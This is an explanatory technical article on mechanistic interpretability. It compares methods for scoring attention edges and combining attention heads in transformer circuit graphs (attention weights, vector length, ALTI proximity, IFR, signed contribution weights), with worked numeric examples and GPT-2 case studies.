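# Scoring attention edges between tokens, and whether the resulting transformer circuits are faithful

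## What an attention edge is

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a prediction, including how information moves between words. When a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", information about the name has to move from the second word to the last. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between words. An attention edge is a connection from one position in the text to another within one layer of the model. Researchers score these edges by importance, keep those that score highly, and offer the remaining network as an account of how the model reached its answer.

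### Tokens, layers and heads

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model. Its layers then keep adding to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position, and it does no processing of its own.

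Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention block first brings in information from other positions, then a feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

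GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has twelve layers of this kind and is tiny by 2026 standards. It still dominates this literature for a practical reason. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding circuits, GPT-2 small was the only model that all the earlier methods supported.

An attention block consists of several heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) that run side by side and add up their results. For a given receiving position, a head computes a "query" from the vector there and a "key" from the vector at each position up to and including it; later positions are out of reach. Matching the query against the keys, and passing the results through a softmax, gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then transforms each source vector, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products. In symbols, the output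 of head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attn}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x_j) = x_j\, L_j\, W^h_V W^h_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at source position $j$ as it enters the layer, written as a row vector, and $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when computing its output for position $i$. The value matrix $W^h_V$ compresses the source vector into the head's smaller space, and the output matrix $W^h_O$ expands the result back to the size of the residual stream. $L_j$ is layer normalisation, which centres and rescales each vector before it enters the head. The formula omits constant bias terms.

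Actual code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but cutting that matrix into one slice per head gives the same numbers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this rearrangement to show why attention weights alone mislead. A head can put a large weight on a token whose transformed vector $f^h(x_j)$ is close to zero, in which case the token contributes almost nothing to the head's output. They found this in the language model BERT with full stops, commas and the special tokens that separate passages.

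The formula is linear only if we hold two quantities fixed at their values for this input. The first is the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides each vector. The second is the attention weights, which depend on the vectors at both ends through the query and the key. Elhage and colleagues fix the weights by imagining two runs of the model, one that records them and one that reuses them as constants. With the weights frozen, the sum exactly describes what each head moved, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to those positions, a gap discussed below.

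### Many heads, one edge

The attention block adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. Writing $x^A_i$ for the stream at position $i$ after the block, and $H$ for the number of heads,

$$x^A_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j).$$

Each term $a^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)$ is a vector, the one that head $h$ carries from position $j$ to position $i$. It is a per-head contribution; Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, call it a sub-edge. Since the order of addition makes no difference, the same sum can run over sources first:

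$$x^A_i = \Big( x_i + \sum_h a^h_{i,i}\, f^h(x_i) \Big) + \sum_{j<i} \Big( \sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j) \Big).$$

Each bracket is one edge. For an earlier position $j$, the attention edge from $j$ to $i$ contains everything this layer's heads carry from $j$ to $i$. The first bracket is the self edge. It contains what the heads carry from position $i$ back to itself, plus $x_i$, the old content of the stream, which passes unchanged through the residual connection (which adds a block's input to its output).

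The Mary and John sentence has fourteen tokens, which gives 105 pairs of source and receiving positions in each layer, including fourteen self edges. Across GPT-2 small's twelve layers, that makes 1,260 edges. Each edge has a contribution from each of the layer's twelve heads, for a total of 15,120.

### Two graphs of one computation

To search for the important connections, researchers draw the model as a graph, and they do so in two quite different ways.

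Ferrando and Voita use a token-position graph. Its nodes are states of the residual stream, one for each position after each attention block and after each feed-forward block. Attention edges run into a node from its own position and all earlier ones. The residual connection and the step through the feed-forward block are also edges, and the feed-forward step stays at one position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, had already used a simpler graph. They weighted its edges by raw attention averaged over the heads, and added an extra weight from each position to itself to represent the residual connection.

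The component graph relies on the residual stream being a sum. A head in the tenth layer reads the sum of the outputs of every earlier head and feed-forward block, so one can draw a direct link from each of those components to that head. Elhage and colleagues describe such links as "virtual weights", obtained by multiplying the output matrix of the earlier component by the input matrix of the later one. In the version that Chen and colleagues set out, each head has an incoming edge from every component in earlier layers, each feed-forward block has those edges plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output has an edge from every component. These direct links replace the residual connection as a separate edge.

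Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in this graph for GPT-2 small, a count that treats each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. The number does not depend on the length of the prompt, because the graph has no token positions.

This is also its main weakness. A component graph that merges all positions can show that a head feeds the output directly, but not that the head took its information from "Mary". Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that automatic methods usually merge positions, so a head that matters at one token is included in the result as if it mattered at all of them. They instead give each head a separate node at each position and link positions through the keys, queries and values, which makes the graph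 much larger.

The token-position graph has the reverse problem. Its route through the sentence is easy to follow, but its edges don't show which earlier component wrote the part of the vector that matters. By the tenth layer, the vector at "Mary" contains the additions of nine attention blocks and nine feed-forward blocks, and an edge leaving this position carries a transformed version of the whole sum.

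### Circuits, and two standard examples

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers keep to explain a behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known one in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. A simple procedure solves it: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They found 26 heads that together do roughly this. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

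The S-inhibition heads add a vector at the last position that changes the name movers' queries and so steers their attention away from "John". As a result, the edge from "Mary" carries a larger vector. A token-position graph with frozen attention weights contains an edge from the second "John" to the last position, but it doesn't show that this edge strengthened the one from "Mary". A component graph with separate query inputs has an edge for that influence. The nodes in Wang and colleagues' graph were heads at particular token positions, so it fit neither type exactly. They traced its connections by experiment, working backwards from the output.

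They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so it measures the choice between the names better than the probability of "Mary" alone. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

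The basic experiment on a circuit is ablation, which means replacing what an edge or component carries with something uninformative, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the output changes. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a kind of constant, so they substituted averages computed over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average still indicates that a name is present, but not which name it is or whether one name occurs twice. Conmy and colleagues prefer to insert the value that the same component takes on one specific other input, mainly because more projects had already used that method. They also report an argument, which they credit to Chan and colleagues (2022), that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that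 could occur.

A counterfactual input is a prompt changed as little as possible so that the original answer is no longer right. In the second standard example, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*) gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 41 is a sensible continuation. Because so many answers are right, they could not use a difference between two logits. They used the total probability of the years above the start year minus that of the rest, and GPT-2 scored 81.7%. The counterfactual input changes 1741 to 1701. A component that had been passing on "41" then passes on "01", and the model gives more probability to years that are too early for the original prompt.

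Hanna and colleagues traced the comparison to the late feed-forward blocks. Those blocks have no access to other positions, so information about "41" must first reach the end of the prompt through an attention edge. Seven heads across five layers carry most of that information.

The choice of counterfactual input matters more than it may seem. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats it as a large part of the task definition. Ferrando and Voita found that their method marks nearly the same heads as active for ordinary start years and for 01, which makes sense because a prompt with 01 still requires a larger number. The greater-than heads became less important when the start year was 00. They take this as a sign that replacement experiments are fragile. That is a fair warning, but their method and replacement experiments measure different things. A head can be equally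 active on both prompts and still carry a different year, and that different year makes the answer wrong in Hanna and colleagues' experiment.

Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model keeps its behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A task can have more than one faithful circuit. Chen and colleagues found two for the Mary and John task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96. Each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The test was lenient, because it required only that the right name come out ahead, by any margin. Even so, the result is a reason to write "a circuit" for a task rather than "the circuit".

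All of this assumes that each edge has a score, but an edge in a token-position graph can combine contributions from several attention heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the twelve heads in layer 10 (counting from zero) share the edge from "Mary" to the last position. Wang and colleagues identified one of them, head 10.0, as a name mover, which raises the logit of the name it attends to. Head 10.7 also attends to the name but lowers that logit. Adding the two heads' output vectors before scoring partly cancels them, whereas scoring each vector separately and then adding the scores can let both raise the edge's score. A scoring method therefore has to specify how to combine the twelve contributions into one number, and that choice may change which edges survive.

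## Scoring what one head carries from one token

A per-head contribution is a vector with hundreds of entries, and a score reduces it to one number. Researchers have tried the attention weight, the vector's length, and its closeness to the sum it is part of. These scores can rank the same contributions quite differently.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the layer has two heads, and the text has two tokens. At position 2, the stream is (4, 0) before the attention block. Head 1 carries (2, 1) to that position from token 1 and (1, 0) from token 2. Head 2 carries (−2, 1) from token 1 and (0, 1) from token 2. Adding all five vectors gives the stream's new state, (5, 3). Head 1's attention weights are 0.6 on token 1 and 0.4 on token 2, and head 2's are 0.8 and 0.2.

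### Weight and length

The model already computes the attention weight $a^h_{i,j}$, so using it as a score takes no extra computation. But the weight is only the factor by which the head scales the transformed vector $f^h(x_j)$, and it doesn't account for that vector's length. Ranking by weight puts head 2's contribution from token 1 first, at 0.8, and its contribution from token 2 last, at 0.2. That last contribution, (0, 1), is 0.2 times (0, 5), while head 1's contribution of (1, 0) is 0.4 times (2.5, 0). Both have length 1, although head 2's weight is half of head 1's.

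Kobayashi and colleagues therefore score the finished product by its Euclidean length:

$$\big\| a^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j) \big\|_2 = a^h_{i,j}\, \big\| f^h(x_j) \big\|_2 .$$

In the example, both contributions from token 1 have length √5, about 2.24, and both from token 2 have length 1.

The two factors in this product can work against each other. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector for the separator token that BERT places between passages, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. They take this as support for the suggestion by Clark and colleagues (2019) that, because a head's weights must sum to one, a head with no useful information to collect puts its weight on the separator, where it does no harm. More frequent words also had shorter transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity),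 but the weights showed no such pattern.

They also tested the scores on a German-to-English translation model, matching each English word to the German word with the highest score and comparing the result with a reference alignment. Scoring by vector length instead of attention weight cut the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0. However, agreement with a reference alignment doesn't prove that the model used those words.

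In current models, the first token of the text plays a role like the separator's. Many heads put much of their attention on it, and researchers call it an attention sink. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the sink's value vector (before the output matrix) in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Its median length was between 5% and 30% of the typical length in the same head. Discarding every sink would still be a mistake, because a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

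It is less clear how much this matters for choosing edges. In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) scored edges in single heads by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, again measured before the output matrix. On GPT-2 small, this product ranked edges only slightly better than the raw weight, and they say either would have supported their main result. They had excluded the first token, which probably removed many of the cases where the weight is most misleading.

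Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found a clearer difference even with the sinks excluded. In every head and layer of four language models with seven to eight billion parameters, they ranked the tokens by score, set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a score is good, zeroing the highest-scoring tokens' vectors should harm prediction a lot, while zeroing the lowest-scoring ones should harm it little. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by the transformed vector's length gave better results, and a score that also used the vector's direction did best at every removal rate.

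### Holding the moving parts still

A score that uses direction must compare each vector with a reference vector. The natural reference is the sum at the receiving position, but the separate vectors add up to that sum only if the attention weights and layer normalisation's standard deviation stay fixed.

In full, the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before each head is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

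Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ a set of learned gains that multiply entry by entry, and $\beta$ a set of learned constants. With $\sigma$ fixed, Ferrando and Voita write everything except $\beta$ as multiplication by one matrix:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = xL + \beta, \qquad L = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \Big( I - \tfrac{1}{d}\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \Big)\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

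where $d$ is the number of entries, $I$ the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The matrix in round brackets subtracts the mean.

BERT normalises after the addition, so the normalised sum has to be split among its parts. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that this split is exact if every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum. For example, take (3, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (2, 1), with all gains equal to one. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so it normalises to (1, −1). Subtracting each part's own mean and dividing by the shared standard deviation gives (0.5, −0.5) twice, which adds up to (1, −1). Dividing each part by its own standard deviation instead would give (1, −1) twice, for a total of (2, −2). The constant $\beta$ belongs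 to no token, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of the scores.

The frozen version matches layer normalisation exactly on one input, but may not match it on others. If the vector doubled to (6, 2), real layer normalisation would still return (1, −1), but the frozen matrix would return (2, −2).

The attention weights raise a harder problem, because each depends on every position the head can read. In the running example, suppose a change to token 1 shifted head 2's weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. Head 2's contribution from token 2 would then grow from (0, 1) to (0, 2.5), even though token 2 had not changed. The formula gives no natural way to decide how much of that vector should count as coming from token 1, so Ferrando and Voita treat the weights as "prediction-specific constants" and credit the whole vector to token 2.

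### Closeness to the sum

With those quantities fixed, the new state of the stream is a plain sum of vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed scoring each vector by how near it lies to $y$. They call their method ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, and information flow routes (IFR), the method of Ferrando and Voita, takes its edge score from it:

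$$\mathrm{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big( \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1,\ 0 \big), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)} .$$

$\|\cdot\|_1$ is the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is $\|y\|_1$ for a vector equal to $y$ and zero for a vector farther from $y$ than the origin is.

Distance is a slightly odd way to measure a contribution, and it helps to take the formula apart. Before the clipping at zero, it is a sum over entries, with one term $|y_k| - |y_k - z_k|$ for each entry $k$. Where $y_k$ is positive, that term equals

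$$c_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } z_k \le y_k, \\ 2y_k - z_k & \text{if } z_k > y_k . \end{cases}$$

When an entry has the same sign as the sum's entry $y_k$, its term $z_k$ equals the entry's absolute value, up to $|y_k|$. Past that point, $z_k$ falls by one for each further unit, reaching zero at $2|y_k|$ and then going negative. When the entry has the opposite sign, or when $y_k$ is zero, $z_k$ is minus the entry's absolute value. The score is the total of these terms, or zero if the total is negative.

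For head 2's contribution from token 1, the first entry subtracts 2 and the second adds 1, so the total is −1, which becomes 0. The distances also give −1, since (5, 3) has L1 length 8 and (−2, 1) lies 7 + 2 = 9 away from it, and 8 − 9 = −1. The scores for the five vectors are as follows.

| Vector joining the sum | Value | Attention weight | Euclidean length | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
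| Residual connection | (4, 0) | none | 4.00 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Head 1 from token 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 | 2.24 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Head 2 from token 1 | (−2, 1) | 0.8 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 from token 2 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Head 2 from token 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.11 |

Head 2's contribution from token 1 scores zero, even though it has the largest attention weight and is tied for the longest vector that any head carries.

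None of these vectors overshoots, so the unclipped totals add up to the L1 length of the sum, which is 4 + 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. Clipping removes the −1 and raises the total to 9, so head 1's contribution from token 1 gets 3/9 instead of 3/8.

The score is harder to interpret when a vector overshoots the sum. The vectors (10, 6) and (−5, −3) also add up to (5, 3). Both score zero, the second because it opposes the sum and the first because it is exactly twice as long as the sum. Both importances are then zero divided by zero. This case is extreme, but milder cancellation can also leave a large, well-aligned vector with a low score.

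Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this score to length. First, the transformed vectors in the models they studied point in widely varying directions, especially in the early layers, so length alone leaves out much of what distinguishes them. Second, a few entries of the residual stream take disproportionately large values, and Euclidean length gives these more weight than L1 length does because it squares every entry. A difference of 10 in one entry counts as much as a hundred differences of 1 under Euclidean length, but only as much as ten under L1 length.

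L1 lengths provide that protection, but they depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the example's axes by 45 degrees preserves all Euclidean lengths and angles, but it lowers the proximity from 1 to 0 for head 2's contribution from token 2.

### Contributions that oppose the sum

Should head 2's contribution from token 1 really count for nothing? If the aim is to find out where the content at position 2 came from, zero is a reasonable answer, since the sum mostly points away from that vector. The answer is much worse if the aim is to find out what would change without it. Removing this contribution would leave (7, 2) instead of (5, 3), a change of 3 in L1 distance. Removing either contribution from token 2, each with a score of 1, would change the sum by only 1. The zero-scored vector also supplies a third of the sum's second entry. Later layers might read only that entry, and proximity has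 no means of knowing, since it never looks past the sum. (Scores based on the effect on the output do, and come later.)

Cunningham and Muça Cirone keep the sign. Their contribution weight measures how far a vector reaches along the direction of the sum:

$$c(z, y) = \frac{\langle y, z \rangle}{\|y\|_2^2} .$$

These scores add up to one without any clipping. For the sum (5, 3), the formula gives 0.59 for the residual connection, 0.38 and 0.15 for head 1's two contributions, and −0.21 and 0.09 for head 2's. The negative score shows that head 2's contribution from token 1 opposes the sum, which is information that proximity discards. That score also depends on which vectors the sum includes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone leave out the residual connection and compare each vector with the output of attention alone, which is (1, 3) in the example. Head 2's contribution from token 1 then scores +0.1,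 so it supports this sum even though it opposes the one that includes the residual connection.

In their removal experiments, they ranked tokens by the absolute value of this score, so strongly opposing vectors counted as important. This worked better than ranking by length, which is some evidence, though not decisive, for counting opposing vectors. They tested neither ALTI's proximity nor a version of their own score with negative values set to zero, so the gain may come simply from taking direction into account.

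Opposition occurs in real models. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this opposition is useful because it cancels the drift that builds up when a head attends weakly to many tokens. If they are right, a graph built on proximity will tend to omit this cancellation.

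*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) also gives some reason to leave opposition out. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into signed contributions from feed-forward units and single attention channels. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the token totaled a median of seven times the net result. Oskin thinks most of this opposition is the model managing its residual stream. On his main model, eight components at the final position were enough to produce the same token when all others there were set to zero. But producing the same token is a lenient test, like the one Chen and colleagues used for their two circuits. Also, a contribution can oppose the predicted token without opposing the sum at its node, and vice versa.

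For circuits, I would not delete a vector just because this score is zero. The score describes the make-up of the sum, and only an ablation can show whether the model's output depends on the vector's contribution.

### How well ALTI's score did in tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using three sets of reviews labelled by sentiment and a task of choosing between a singular and a plural verb. They multiplied the scores through all the layers to get one score per input token. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens, up to half the text, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. In a second test they kept only those tokens. Good scores should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second.

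To isolate the effect of proximity, they compared it with vector length, using Euclidean distance for both. For BERT on short film reviews, deleting the top tokens lowered the probability by an average of 0.300 with proximity and 0.134 with length. Keeping only the top tokens lowered it by 0.045 with proximity and 0.180 with length. Proximity did better on both tests in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Raw attention weights, combined over layers by Abnar and Zuidema's method, did worse than either on the same reviews, with drops of 0.074 when the top tokens were deleted and 0.270 when only the top tokens were kept.

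Most of the improvement over length came from comparing each vector with the sum. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance added less, raising the fall in the deletion test from 0.300 to 0.317 for BERT and from 0.230 to 0.269 for RoBERTa. L1 did better in eleven of the twelve combinations. ALTI also beat the gradient-based scores on average, and its sets of important tokens were more similar than theirs across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

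These are good results for ranking input tokens, but ranking edges in a circuit is a quite different task. Deleting words also produces odd text that the model may handle badly for unrelated reasons. ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the model, so it can't show why the model chose one class over another, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Ferrando and Voita chose the score partly for its simplicity and partly because it had worked well elsewhere, for instance in detecting translations with invented content. Their method, IFR, scores each head's vector separately, whereas ALTI adds the heads' vectors together before scoring them, so ALTI's tests don't directly support the per-head scores in the table above.

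## Combining the heads into one edge score

Information flow routes (IFR) gets an edge score by adding up the scores of the heads. For a receiving position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, Ferrando and Voita define

$$e_{i,j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{importance}\big(a^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j),\ x^A_i\big).$$

The self edge's score has one more term, the score of the residual connection. Each importance is a share of the total proximity at the receiving position, so the scores of all the edges entering a node add up to one. In the running example, head 1's contribution from token 1 has a share of 3/9 and head 2's has a share of zero. The edge from token 1 therefore has a score of 0.33, and the self edge has the remaining 0.67.

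In ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues reverse this order, first adding the vectors that all the heads carry from one source and then scoring the total. Adding (2, 1) and (−2, 1) gives (0, 2), which is at an L1 distance of 6 from the sum (5, 3), so its proximity is 8 − 6 = 2. The self edge's total is (5, 1), with a proximity of 6. The edge from token 1 therefore scores 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, IFR's rule keeps this edge but ALTI's drops it.

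Head 2 causes the difference. It gets −1 when scored alone, and clipping raises that to zero, so it doesn't reduce head 1's score of 3. If the vectors are added first, its first entry cancels head 1's and only the second entries remain. Clipping also changes the scores of edges without opposing heads, because all edges share a denominator. The self edge has a proximity of 6 under both rules, but its score is 0.67 under IFR's rule and 0.75 under ALTI's.

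The gap is wider for vector length. The lengths of the two vectors from token 1 add up to 4.47, while their sum has length 2. The sum of the lengths is never less than the length of the sum, and the two are equal only when the heads' vectors point the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 paper used the length of the summed vector. So when Ferrando and colleagues compared proximity with length, both scores used vectors already added over heads, and the comparison can't show whether it is better to add the heads before or after scoring.

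### When the two orders agree

Let $s_k$ be the sign of the sum's entry $y_k$. As long as no entry of a vector $z$ overshoots the matching entry of $y$, the proximity before clipping is

$$p(z) = \sum_k s_k z_k .$$

This is linear, so $p(z + z') = p(z) + p(z')$, and the order makes no difference. For the final scores to match, no contribution or merged edge at the node can overshoot in any entry or have a negative score, which clipping would remove. Where $y_k$ is zero, any non-zero entry counts as overshooting. The proximities then add up to $\|y\|_1$ in either order, so the denominators are equal too. Nothing overshoots in the running example, so clipping causes the whole difference between the two orders. Without clipping, both would give (3 − 1)/8.

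Clipping alone can only make an edge's summed proximity larger than the proximity of its summed vector, but overshooting can make it larger or smaller. Suppose two heads each carry (4, 0) along one edge, and vectors of (−3, 0) and (0, 3) arrive from elsewhere, so the sum is again (5, 3). Each head's vector has a proximity of 4, and adding these gives the edge a score of 8/11, or 0.73. If the two vectors are summed first, the result, (8, 0), overshoots and has a proximity of 2, which lowers the edge's score to 2/5, or 0.4.

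Suppose the two heads carry (12, 0) and (−8, 0), and a vector of (1, 3) arrives from elsewhere. The first head scores zero because it overshoots the sum too far, and the second scores zero because it opposes the sum, so IFR's rule gives the edge a score of zero. Added together, the heads supply (4, 0), which accounts for half of the total proximity at the node. Scoring the heads before adding them, as IFR does, can therefore miss an edge that ranks highly when the heads are added first, as in ALTI.

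A score that is linear throughout avoids the problem, because the heads' scores add up to the score of their summed vector. For example, Cunningham and Muça Cirone's signed score gives 13/34 for head 1, −7/34 for head 2, and 6/34 for their summed vector.

One reason to add the vectors first when judging whole edges is that later layers read the residual stream, which contains only the sum of the heads' contributions. Removing the whole edge from token 1 would take (0, 2) out of the stream, a change of 2 in L1 distance, which equals the proximity of the summed vector. Removing only head 1's contribution would change the stream by 3, the proximity that IFR credits to the edge. So ALTI's order fits an ablation of whole edges, while per-head scores fit an ablation of single heads' contributions. This argument rests only on the arithmetic, though, and a later layer may respond far more strongly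 to one direction than to another.

### Filtering the heads before the sum

In their experiments, before summing over heads, Ferrando and Voita deleted every per-head score below the threshold $\tau$ (including the residual connection's score if it was below $\tau$) and rescaled the remaining scores at the node to sum to one again. In the running example, a $\tau$ of 0.2 leaves only the residual connection's score of 4/9 and the score of 3/9 for head 1's contribution from token 1. Dividing by their total of 7/9 gives 4/7 and 3/7. The score of the edge from token 1 therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.43, although what the edge carries has not changed.

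Ferrando and Voita say they "didn't notice significant differences" between the two versions, but they give no figures. The versions must differ when many heads each have a small score on the same edge. If twelve heads each have a score of 0.03, their sum is 0.36, more than a third of everything entering the node. At a $\tau$ of 0.04, which Ferrando and Voita used for their graph of the Mary and John sentence, the filter deletes all twelve scores and the edge disappears.

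With $H$ heads, the filter can delete an edge whose total score is almost $H\tau$. This limit is 0.48 for GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.04. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 heads per layer, it is 0.32 at the threshold of 0.01 that Ferrando and Voita used for that model.

With the filter, an edge from an earlier position survives exactly when its largest per-head score exceeds $\tau$, apart from exact ties. If every head on the edge is below $\tau$, the edge's score is zero. If at least one head reaches $\tau$, rescaling can only raise that head's score, so the edge passes the threshold too. The sum affects the edge's score but not whether the edge survives. The filtered graph therefore never contains an edge that the unfiltered graph lacks at the same threshold.

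How many edges the filter loses depends on how evenly importance is spread across the heads. At the last position of the Mary and John sentence, each layer sums 169 vectors (twelve heads times fourteen sources, plus the residual connection). An equal share would be about 0.006, so a single head needs nearly seven times that to reach 0.04. Ferrando and Voita found no significant difference, which would make sense if most important edges had one dominant head. They did find that, in Llama 2 7B, heads that mainly attend to the previous token were nearly always by far the most important in their layers.

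Filtering makes it possible to identify which heads belong to a graph. Ferrando and Voita count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its contributions is in the final graph, and they used this count to compare their graphs with the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Without a filter, every edge in the graph would include all twelve of its heads, and the count would be nearly uninformative.

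### Averages, maxima and separate heads

Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method of multiplying attention matrices through the layers, starts by averaging the attention weights over heads, a choice they made "for simplicity". In the running example, the average is 0.70 for token 1 and 0.30 for token 2, and rollout then halves the 0.70 to account for the residual connection. Because attention weights are never negative, the average cannot show that the two heads partly cancel.

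Averaging IFR's scores across heads instead of adding them would give the edge from token 1 a score of 0.17. The average is the sum divided by the number of heads, so edges from earlier positions would keep their order and only the threshold would need to change.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, also average over heads, but two of their three versions first bring in gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an attention weight. One version multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and then averages:

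$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(A^h \odot \nabla A^h,\ 0\big).$$

If two heads have products of 0.3 and −0.3 on the same edge, this version gives 0.15 because it clips negative products to zero before averaging. Averaging first would give zero. Like IFR, it discards opposing contributions before combining the heads, although the underlying score is quite different. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that one of their versions beat earlier methods of scoring input tokens in most tests. The three versions average different quantities, so those results don't isolate the effect of clipping first.

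Another option is to use only the largest score among the heads. With IFR's scores, the edge from token 1 gets 0.33, the same as adding the heads' scores, because head 2 adds nothing. With attention weights, the edge gets 0.8 from head 2, whose vector opposes the vector sum.

The remaining option is to keep the heads separate. Manvi and Tajreen define each edge by its layer, head, source position and receiving position, so two heads that connect the same positions form two edges. The table compares all these rules on the edge from token 1.

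| Rule | Edge from token 1 |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight, before rollout's adjustment | 0.70 |
| Score each head, then sum (IFR) | 0.33 |
| Filter at 0.2, rescale, then sum (IFR in practice) | 0.43 |
| Add the vectors, then score (ALTI) | 0.25 |
| Largest per-head importance | 0.33 |
| Heads kept separate | 0.33 and 0 |
| Sum of vector lengths | 4.47 |
| Length of the summed vector | 2.00 |

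A single threshold can't serve every row. Lengths have no upper limit, and even the scores that are shares divide the total differently.

### Why merge the heads

The simplest reason to combine heads is to reduce the number of edges. Keeping heads separate turns the 1,260 edges of the Mary and John graph into 15,120, which is too many to inspect by eye without first applying a threshold.

Abnar and Zuidema give a more technical reason. The feed-forward block mixes the heads' contributions at a position, so no head's output stays separate on its way to the next layer. Heads are also numbered separately in each layer, so the third head of one layer has no special link to the third head of the next.

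A graph that followed each head number separately through the layers would miss real routes. *Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2025) gives an example with three positions. One head carries information from the first position to the second, and another carries it from the second to the third. Neither head alone can get information from the first position to the third in two steps, but an equal mixture of the two can, with a strength of 1/16 in the paper's model. That model treats the heads as a weighted average, so it leaves out any cancellation between their vectors. The example also doesn't require a single score per edge, because Manvi and Tajreen's separate edges meet at shared token positions, where a path can arrive through one head and leave through another.

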